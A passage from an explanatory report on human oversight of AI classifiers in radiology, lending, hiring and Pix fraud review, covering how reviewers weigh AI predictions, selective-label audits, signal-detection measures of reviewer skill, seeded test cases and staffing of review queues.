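| What double-counting would do to the estimate | Share of readings | Change in average error after seeing the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Move it the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
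| Move it the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Move it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost zero.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They priced a human reading at $10 and a false positive at half the cost of a miss. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should take part in only about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would always do at least as well with the prediction as without it, and at $10,000 per miss they should use it to handle about 79% of cases.

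These shares depend on the method. Gao and colleagues' system involved radiologists in far more of the airspace opacity cases when using their time carried no penalty. However, it could also use the image to decide when to involve them, and it scored probabilities instead of assigning values to decisions.

### How far the result extends

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate model would probably decide more cases alone, as happened when Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o with a stronger model in their calculations. But it might not be easier for radiologists to work with, because even a better reading of the same image can overlap with theirs.

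A panel of experts can also be wrong, although the main results held under several other standards, including one that kept only clear-cut cases. The panel saw the clinical history, so some of the benefit of showing it to radiologists may come from giving them the same information as the panel.

Participants had little time to learn how the tool behaved. They received written instructions, a video and 50 examples with the AI's output, though about 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through several years of real use of an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from the rate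 of agreement. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all.

The effect of AI also varies between radiologists, which the average does not show. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the 227 radiologists across 15 findings, turning each probability into a yes or no. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more, as did those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. If a hospital can measure these differences, it could use them to decide who should see the AI's output. The next section covers measuring reviewers' skill.

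### When people and AI do better together

The radiologists' results resemble those in many other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used non-generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the same experiment.

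When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

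In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find and read new studies. It covers 420 papers on generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are more relevant to the systems that most banks and lenders use. The pattern was the same as in 2024. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

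An organisation that cannot let the AI decide alone, for example for legal reasons, may care more about whether people do better with AI than without it. Several newer medical studies found that they do. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the accuracy of senior residents (doctors in specialist training) from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, which could be due to chance. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the three least experienced of the five clinicians improved with AI. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, however, AI made little difference to how consistent radiologists' scores were.

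In a few studies, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images* reports that two radiologists graded inflammation of the pelvic joints with 86.2% and 83.9% accuracy on their own, and 93.1% and 92.3% when they graded the cases again with AI. The AI alone scored 85.4%. Some of the improvement may come from looking at each case twice. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 10%, but they were deciding how much stock to order, which is not classification.

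People can improve on a strong AI only by catching its errors, and they often miss them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 1,886 questions on subjects from general knowledge to deception. The AI was wrong and the person right on only 8.9% of them. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did not help identify those questions. On questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by overruling wrong ones.

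### False alarms and misses

Reviewers also learn from the errors they notice. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting on an alert, from reliance, assuming all is well when there is no alert. A perfect reasoner would base compliance on precision, the share of alerts that are real, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative.

In the earlier payments example, most alerts are false, which encourages reviewers to dismiss them. Fraud is very rare among the payments that raised no alert, so anyone who spot-checked those payments would find nothing for weeks and might reasonably stop.

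Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. For one group, an alarm sounded at every failure but also in 80% of the normal trials. For another, it gave no false alarms but missed 80% of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

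Students whose alarm gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alarm missed some failures or students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even then. So false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, even though this alarm never missed a failure. The students whose alarm missed some failures acted on every real alert and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

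That last figure should not reassure a bank or a hospital, because people have good reason to keep looking when an alarm misses most failures, and less reason when a good classifier misses few. People are also bad at finding rare things, with or without AI. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people without medical training search 300 mammograms each, of which 10% contained a cancer. A computer message correctly flagged two-thirds of the cancers. In some versions the other images had no message, and in others they were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Participants missed fewer cancers when only flagged images had a message and it said definitely that a cancer was present. An organisation that wants people to keep checking unflagged cases should therefore be careful about marking them as clear.

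### Which remedies work

Most remedies researchers have tested aim to reduce over-reliance. They may be the wrong choice for reviewers like those in the X-ray experiment, who already gave the AI too little weight.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's score is among the best-supported approaches. Patterson and Kunar report that in earlier laboratory work, people detected more cancers when they read a mammogram alone before seeing the computer's marks than when they saw the marks from the start. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also notes that over-reliance is stronger when the marks are present from the start. Judging first makes reviewers search the whole image, but it adds time to every case. Reviewers also still don't know how much of the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, so the cause of double-counting remains.

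*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. A reviewer could easily check an explanation that points to a mismatched address on a loan application, but a radiologist shown a highlighted region of a scan may still have to work out the whole diagnosis. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 update found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

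Prompts to reflect range from a general warning to a screen that hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has given one. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings about the computer's errors reduced false alarms, but they reduced misses only when cancers were common, which does not help in screening, where cancers are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were more motivated or received invented figures about their own errors. An employer could not honestly use invented figures, but could tell reviewers how many real cases they had missed.

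The evidence for lighter caseloads is much weaker. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, each radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while rejections of the AI's flags fell. Many other things changed over those years, so the higher workload may not have caused the fall. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Their experience supports giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases, but the workshops did not measure whether reviewers would then catch more errors.

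The case for giving reviewers real authority to disagree also rests mainly on argument. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS report, adds that reviewers should be able to act without fear of repercussions. Suppose a bank asks its analysts to justify every override but never asks why they agreed with the score. An analyst who is 60% sure that the system is wrong may still accept its answer, because disagreeing takes longer and the analyst alone would be responsible for a mistaken override. Better explanations or more training would not change those incentives, but the bank could change them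 by asking for reasons in a random sample of both agreements and overrides.

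## Finding the errors that the classifier and its reviewers miss

A wrong decision can go unnoticed because nobody reviewed the case or because the reviewer missed the error. Each problem needs its own tests, since an audit of unreviewed cases doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many decisions prevent the outcome that would most reliably show whether they were right. A declined borrower never gets the chance to repay or default, a rejected applicant never does the job, and no one learns that a blocked payment was honest unless the customer complains. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. One of its examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

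| Use | Decision that hides the outcome | What nobody learns | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Blocking a payment | Whether it was honest | False positives |
| Medical imaging | Ordering no further tests | Whether the patient has the disease | Misses |
| Hiring | Rejecting an applicant | How well they would have done the job | Good applicants turned away |
| Underwriting | Refusing a loan | Whether the borrower would have repaid | False positives |

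Some of the cancers that breast screening misses show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening appointments. A lender that refuses a loan cannot check its decision in this way, because there is no repayment to observe.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the AI would have refused a borrower whom the loan officers had approved, the company could check whether that borrower had defaulted. It had no repayment record for applicants whom the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the AI would have been right to approve them. D'Amour adds that bad loans cost the lender money, while wrong refusals mostly harm the applicants. A lender that judges its classifier by loan losses therefore overlooks the harm to applicants who are wrongly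 refused.

### How retraining preserves the error

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. Its classifier predicts a 15% risk for people who recently arrived from abroad, because they have short credit histories, but only 6% of them would default. The lender refuses them all. A year later it retrains the classifier on the loans it made. Those loans include nobody from this group, so the new data provide no evidence that the 15% is wrong, and the refusals continue. The classifier's measured accuracy may still be excellent, because the lender can measure it only on borrowers it approved.

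Retraining tends to correct the opposite error, an underestimate of risk, more easily. If the classifier had put the group's risk at 6% when it was really 15%, the lender would have approved these applicants, seen some of them default and learned from the losses.

Human judgment can make the data even more misleading. Suppose underwriters approve 100 of 1,000 applicants from another group after phone calls convince them that those 100 have secure jobs. Only two of the 100 default. If nobody recorded the calls, the retrained classifier learns that this group has a default rate of 2%. It may then approve everyone in the group, including people the underwriters had good reason to refuse. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

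If a bank records every blocked payment as fraud because it has no better information, it trains its next classifier to repeat the last one's false positives.

### Auditing a sample

The simplest check is to have people review a random sample of the cases the system decided alone. Even if this audit finds no errors, the system may still have made some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest plausible error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3 ÷ n. An audit that finds no errors in 3,000 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1 in 1,000.

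An audit that finds no missed fraud may be less reassuring than it sounds. In the earlier payments example, the classifier caught 800 frauds and left 200 among 989,210 unflagged payments. An auditor who checked 3,000 of those payments, which would take 300 hours at six minutes each, would find no fraud about 55% of the time. But that result could not rule out a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000 among the unflagged payments, which would mean 989 missed frauds, more than the classifier caught.

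The bank can learn more from the same 300 hours by sampling unevenly. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged payments have scores just below the threshold and contain 120 of the 200 missed frauds. If auditors check 2,000 of these at random, they will find 12 frauds on average. Because they checked one payment in ten, they multiply by ten, which gives the correct estimate of 120. Auditors can use the other 1,000 checks on the remaining 969,210 payments. They will probably find no fraud there, but without these checks the bank would have no chance of noticing frauds that the classifier scores as very safe.

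Auditors also make mistakes, and in some fields further review cannot show whether a decision was correct. A second reviewer of a declined loan application can only give another opinion on whether the applicant would have repaid, because the lender would have to make the loan to find out.

### Approving some cases to learn from them

A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it earns 400 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on each default, and it approves 500 new arrivals whose predicted default rate is 15%. If the prediction is right, 75 default and the lender loses 130,000. If the true rate is 6%, only 30 default and the lender earns 68,000. A sample of 500 loans is enough to distinguish a 6% default rate from a 15% one.

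Borrowers can be harmed too. If the score is right, 75 people end up with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record, partly because the lender wanted data. It would be unethical to lend to people when good evidence shows they are likely to default. Small loans to applicants near the threshold, or to a group whose scores are based on very little data, are easier to defend.

The ethics differ in other fields. A bank that releases suspected fraudulent transactions at random risks its customers' savings, when it could phone the customers instead. A hospital can reasonably send a random sample of unflagged scans to a radiologist, though this may lead to some needless biopsies. It could not reasonably withhold follow-up from flagged patients to see which of them became ill.

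Such tests are most useful when an organisation has the least knowledge. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* analyses a simple case in which the decision-maker ignores all differences between individuals. In that case, the best policy is a threshold that gets stricter as the decision-maker observes more outcomes.

In hiring, the test can require no more than an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as data analysis. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance it picked the one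 whose prediction was less certain, and then learned from the result.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the standard algorithm, but it gave far more interviews to groups about which the company had little data. These are estimates from old records, since nobody ran the algorithms live. Most of the applicants the algorithms chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred their results from similar applicants who had. That inference is plausible here because recruiters saw little beyond the recorded information. "Hired" means that the applicant satisfied the company's interviewers and accepted the offer, and the researchers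 had data on later job performance for only a few people.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

An organisation that can't run such tests can try to fill the gaps with statistics. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019) defines reject inference as assigning outcomes to applicants whom the lender turned down. In one version, self-learning, a classifier trains on approved borrowers, predicts the outcomes of some declined applicants, and then trains again on both. This costs little and puts no borrower at risk. But the predictions come from the classifier whose errors the lender wants to find, which would fill in the new arrivals' missing outcomes using the same mistaken 15%.

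In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues reported that their version of reject inference improved on earlier ones with a real lender's data. But in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024) concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit scoring. They had more success leaving the training data unchanged and correcting how lenders estimate a classifier's accuracy. Using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

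No statistical method can replace outcomes that are missing altogether. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of approval. If every underwriter always refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar borrowers to learn from.

Underwriters who disagree are more useful, because a lenient one approves people whom a strict one would refuse. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two underwriters, 1,000 each. The strict one approves 700, of whom 56 default. The lenient one approves 900. The lender sets aside the 200 of those 900 loans that the classifier scores as riskiest and counts the defaults among the other 700, whose outcomes it already knows. If only 42 defaulted, the classifier would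 have done better than the strict underwriter while approving as many people.

This comparison uses existing records and exposes nobody to new risk, but it works only if cases are assigned to reviewers more or less at random. It also provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient underwriter refused. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges similarly in their 2018 work on bail. Li and colleagues used differences between recruiters and found that the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the strict recruiters were apparently not spotting quality that the records left out.

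Where decision-makers did act on unrecorded information, researchers can often determine only a range for the error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for some measures of error, and exact values only under stronger assumptions.

### Why the override rate misleads

Oversight of the cases that people do review depends on whether they notice the system's errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating the reviewer as a detector of errors. They apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

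The theory separates two things. One is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, written d′ ("d-prime"). Psychologists call this sensitivity, but it is not the same as a classifier's sensitivity, which ignores false alarms. The other is the criterion, c, which is how much evidence of an error the reviewer wants before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

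d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F is the share of correct outputs they override. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones has a d′ of 0. A high criterion means that the reviewer is reluctant to override.

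Suppose three reviewers receive the same 1,000 cases, and the AI is wrong about 50 of them. Each case has two possible answers, so overriding a correct output always creates an error.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95 | 0 | 1.6 |
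| Suspicious | 107 | 47 | 60 | 63 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The careful and random reviewers both override 5% of the AI's decisions, which matches its true error rate. The careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors, while the random one nearly doubles them, but a manager who looked only at the override rate would think both were doing well.

The suspicious reviewer is as good as the careful one at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, but overrides the AI on weaker evidence. This reviewer's final decisions contain more errors than the AI made alone, but only three of the AI's errors remain. The suspicious reviewer is preferable if missing an AI error does more than about seven times as much harm as overturning a correct output.

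The same source gives a formula for the best criterion. Leaving aside any separate reward for correct decisions, a reviewer should override when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by at least this factor:

(share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a mistaken override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and a missed error does as much harm as a mistaken override, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm, this factor falls to 0.38, and the reviewer should override even when the evidence slightly favours the AI.

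Measuring d′ and c separately also helps to choose a remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check AI advice, notes that a checker's accuracy can change because it detects errors better or because it flags advice more readily. Training might help a reviewer with a low d′. A reviewer with a good d′ and the wrong criterion may only need to know how serious each kind of mistake is.

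*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. The log helps explain individual decisions, but measuring reviewers' sensitivity to errors (d′) also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Langer and colleagues add that someone must choose a standard of fairness before outputs can be judged unfair. A recruiter who overrides a ranking because it favours men may be correcting an error under one definition of fairness but creating one under another.

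### Seeded test cases

A company can test its reviewers by planting outputs it knows are wrong. A bank, for example, could add old, confirmed frauds with low fraud scores and legitimate payments with high ones to an analyst's queue, then count how many of each the analyst gets right.

Airports have similarly tested their screeners for years by having X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item and immediately learn whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did better on the tests were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. This matters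 because the inserted images can look artificial, and earlier research had left it unclear whether the scores reflected screeners' ability to detect real threats.

Reaching a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, took about 100 seeded images per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

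The airport put a test image in 2.9% of bags, so 100 tests required about 3,450 bags. A fraud analyst who handles 80 alerts a day would take about 43 working days to review that many. An underwriter who handles ten applications a day would take 345 days. For slower work, an organisation may have to test the team as a whole or set aside time for a separate exam.

The airport recorded only whether screeners found the planted items, so someone who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. A test for reviewers should therefore include correct outputs as well as errors. Small tests also need a correction, because a reviewer who catches five errors out of five would have an infinite d′. The usual one adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which turns 100% into 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%.

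Test conditions should match the real job, especially the time allowed. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. People may respond differently, but a bank whose analysts normally have six minutes per case will learn little about their usual performance by giving them 20 minutes per test case.

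Seeding test cases takes up reviewers' time and involves some deception. Telling staff that the tests exist, as the airport did, makes the practice fairer. The organisation must remove each planted case before it has any effect, so that no real applicant is refused because of a test. In an emergency department, a fake scan could delay a patient, so hospitals should run those tests outside the live queue.

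### Blind second review

A second reviewer can judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. This roughly doubles the review work for each sampled case, but it needs no invented cases and, in most settings, puts nobody at risk.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 of the AI's errors and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all the errors, there are about 50 in total. The two found 46 between them, so both reviewers missed about four. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations.

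The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. But both will probably miss the hardest ones, so the true number of errors is likely to be higher. When the reviewers disagree, someone has to find out who was right, and two reviewers with the same training can agree on a wrong answer.

### Comparing the AI, the person and both

None of these tests shows whether reviewers decide better with the AI than without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that can show this, even when outcomes are missing. A person makes every decision but sees the AI's advice only in randomly selected cases.

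Suppose a lender splits 2,000 applications at random into two halves, and underwriters approve 700 in each. In the half they judge without the AI's scores, 70 borrowers default. In the half they judge with the scores, 50 do. Nobody knows how many refused applicants would have defaulted, but because the split was random, both halves began with about the same number of future defaulters. The underwriters who saw the scores must therefore have refused about 20 more of them. Since each half had 300 refusals, they also refused about 20 fewer people who would have repaid. The scores prevented about 40 errors in total, though a real trial would need more cases to rule out luck. The method also assumes that seeing the score affects repayment only through the underwriter's decision.

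The trial provides less information about how the AI would perform alone. If the AI would have approved 60 people whom the underwriters refused, it could be right about all 60 or wrong about all 60, because nobody sees what would have happened had they been approved. The trial can therefore give only a range for the AI's error rate. Its advantage is that an untested system never makes real decisions. Withholding the AI's advice from some cases is also fair as long as nobody knows whether the advice helps, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that it does.

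Trials like this are expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that organisations need people trained in research methods to run them, and may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their trial on about 1,900 bail hearings in Wisconsin. A simple scoring formula recommended either release without payment or cash bail, and the judge saw its recommendation in about half of the hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% after seeing it, but the judge made just as many errors either way. The formula alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime,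 in particular because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have done neither.

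## Fraud detection: reviewing payments before the money is gone

A fraud review is useful only if it finishes before the money is out of reach. An instant transfer settles in seconds, so a person can review it in time only if the bank holds it first. Other kinds of fraud work leave more time, and acting hastily in those cases can do more harm than acting slowly.

### From score to settlement

Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, handled about 5.9 billion payments a month in 2025. Suppose a customer uses it at 2 p.m. to send 2,000 reais to someone they have never paid before. The bank's classifier scores the payment immediately. It can draw on the customer's history and on a central directory, which lists the age of the recipient's account, how many payments it has received and whether other banks have marked it for fraud.

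If the score is low, the bank passes the payment and cannot reverse it. If the score is very high, the bank can refuse the payment. If the score is in between, the bank can hold the payment for an analyst to review, for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In *PixSim*, the Pix fraud simulator mentioned earlier, a held payment settles if nobody has decided by the deadline, as the Brazilian rules require.

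The analysts therefore have until 2:30. An analyst who opens the case at 2:20 has ten minutes to check it and perhaps phone the customer. If they are all busy until 2:35, the payment goes through even though the classifier flagged it.

After settlement, the bank can only try to get the money back. The victim reports the fraud, and the recipient's bank freezes whatever is left in the account. In 2025 this process returned about 9% of the value of the claims that banks accepted. Another 52% was unrecoverable because the account was already empty. In a case from the central bank's training material, criminals moved money from five victims through four "mule" accounts, which exist to pass on stolen funds. Each mule forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived, and 863,000 reais went through four transfers in under five hours.

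Brazil has since made recovery faster. Victims can now report fraud in their banking app, and the recipient's bank freezes the money before it analyses the claim. Recovery rose to 14% between February and April 2026, but banks also accepted fewer, larger claims, so the new rules may not explain the whole rise. Since May, banks have also had to trace money into the next accounts. *PixSim* projects that this could raise recovery to about 24% of the lost money.

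The recipient's bank has more time to review a payment than the sender's. It can freeze a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours, long enough for a proper investigation, but an honest recipient may then wait three days for their money.

When a hold expires, the choice between releasing and refusing the payment depends on the costs. Suppose 6% of held payments are fraudulent, and a missed fraud costs 500, as in the earlier example. Releasing an expired payment then has an expected cost of 30. Refusing it has an expected cost of 9.40 if a wrong refusal costs 10, but 188 if a wrong refusal costs 200 because the payment is a house deposit. Where the rules require release, a bank can still refuse the riskiest payments before the deadline if it can see that no analyst will reach them.

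### Staffing the queue

*PixSim* assumes a median review time of six minutes, or an average of about seven. At that rate, one analyst can finish about four reviews in a 30-minute window, and six analysts can finish about 25. If 40 alerts arrive together at lunchtime, about 15 payments will settle unreviewed, even if the same team was idle at dawn.

To test this, the simulation kept total analyst hours fixed. When the hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired, compared with 2% when shifts followed the pattern of arrivals.

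It also compared two rules for choosing which payments to hold. The fixed rule holds payments that score above one threshold and automatically refuses those above a higher one. The queue-aware rule never refuses a payment automatically, but it raises the threshold for a hold as the queue gets longer, so analysts receive fewer alerts when they are busy. All the results in the table are simulated.

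| Team | Rule | Alerts that expired | Victims' money stopped before it left | Victims' money lost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | Fixed | 2% | 57% | 12% |
| | Queue-aware | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| Six analysts, spread evenly over the day | Fixed | 52% | 36% | 27% |
| | Queue-aware | 3% | 45% | 27% |
| Three analysts, shifts matched to arrivals | Fixed | 77% | 24% | 32% |
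| | Queue-aware | 12% | 40% | 31% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78% of the money. The fixed rule did best with a full team because it dealt with the most suspicious payments without using analyst time. Halving the team removed that advantage. An early run suggested that the queue-aware rule might do better than all the others with four analysts, but a second set of runs did not confirm this.

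The column on money stopped before it left is more relevant for a single bank. The simulation applies the same rule at every bank in Brazil, so a fraud that gets past the victim's bank may still be caught when a mule tries to forward the money. A bank acting alone cannot count on other banks to catch what it misses. If its team is small, it would probably do better with the queue-aware rule, which stopped 40% of the money at the first step, compared with 24%.

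The hold times and the 9% recovery rate for 2025 are real, but the analysts' speed and accuracy and the cost of a wrong refusal are assumptions. There are no public data on how well banks' classifiers perform on Pix, and the simulated one may perform better than theirs. With a weaker classifier, the fixed rule lost 57% of victims' money even with a full team.

Under these assumptions, analysts can cause most of the wrong refusals. With the full team, the fixed rule led to 404 refusals of honest payments over 20 days. Analysts made 361 of these because they reviewed so many honest payments and wrongly refused 3% of them. A bank that wants fewer wrong refusals may need to look at its analysts' decisions before it adjusts the automatic block.

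### Asking the customer

While a payment is pending, the bank can ask the customer about it. Customers know whether they made the payment, which an analyst can only infer, and an automatic message takes none of the analysts' time.

How useful the customer's answer is depends on the type of fraud. If a criminal has taken over the account and the bank reaches the real customer, "I didn't make this payment" settles whether the payment is fraudulent. To reach the real customer, the bank has to use a channel the criminal does not control, such as a phone number that has not changed recently.

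In an authorised scam, the customer makes the payment themselves, perhaps because a caller pretending to be from the bank told them to move their savings to a "safe" account. If the bank asks whether they made the payment, victims will say yes about as readily as customers making legitimate payments, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the bank learns almost nothing from it. Asking makes things worse if the analyst is reassured by the answer and releases the payment.

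*PixSim* assumes that 63% of frauds are scams of this general kind and 21% are account takeovers, though no public source gives the real mix. If those shares are roughly right, a yes-or-no message cannot help with most frauds. The bank would do better to ask what the payment is for, whether someone contacted the customer about it, and whether that person told them what to say to the bank. Scammers may have coached their victims, so a phone call will probably reveal more than a form, but it takes analysts' time. A bank could test this by asking the longer questions about a random half of its held payments and comparing the losses customers later report in the two halves.

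### Card payments and money-laundering alerts

The bank has even less time to review a card payment before approving it, because the shop is waiting. But approval is less final than a Pix transfer. The shop usually receives the money later, and a cardholder can dispute a payment they don't recognise and ask their bank to reclaim the money. Analysts can therefore do much of their work after the purchase, when they decide whether to block the card before it is used again. Disputes also reveal many of the frauds the classifier missed.

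Reviewers have much more time to act on money-laundering alerts. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes the usual process, in which a monitoring system raises an alarm and a bank officer either dismisses it or reports it to the national authority that collects such reports. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds a third option, which is to keep monitoring the account.

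This option is useful because waiting can produce evidence. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags suspected mule accounts and writes an explanation for each alert. A bank's three full-time analysts used it for a month. They said it could help them find risky accounts that had so far moved little money, which they could then watch for a few weeks. Such accounts, they said, often showed clearer signs of crime in that time. This is their impression from one month of use, but a 30-minute hold would not allow this kind of review.

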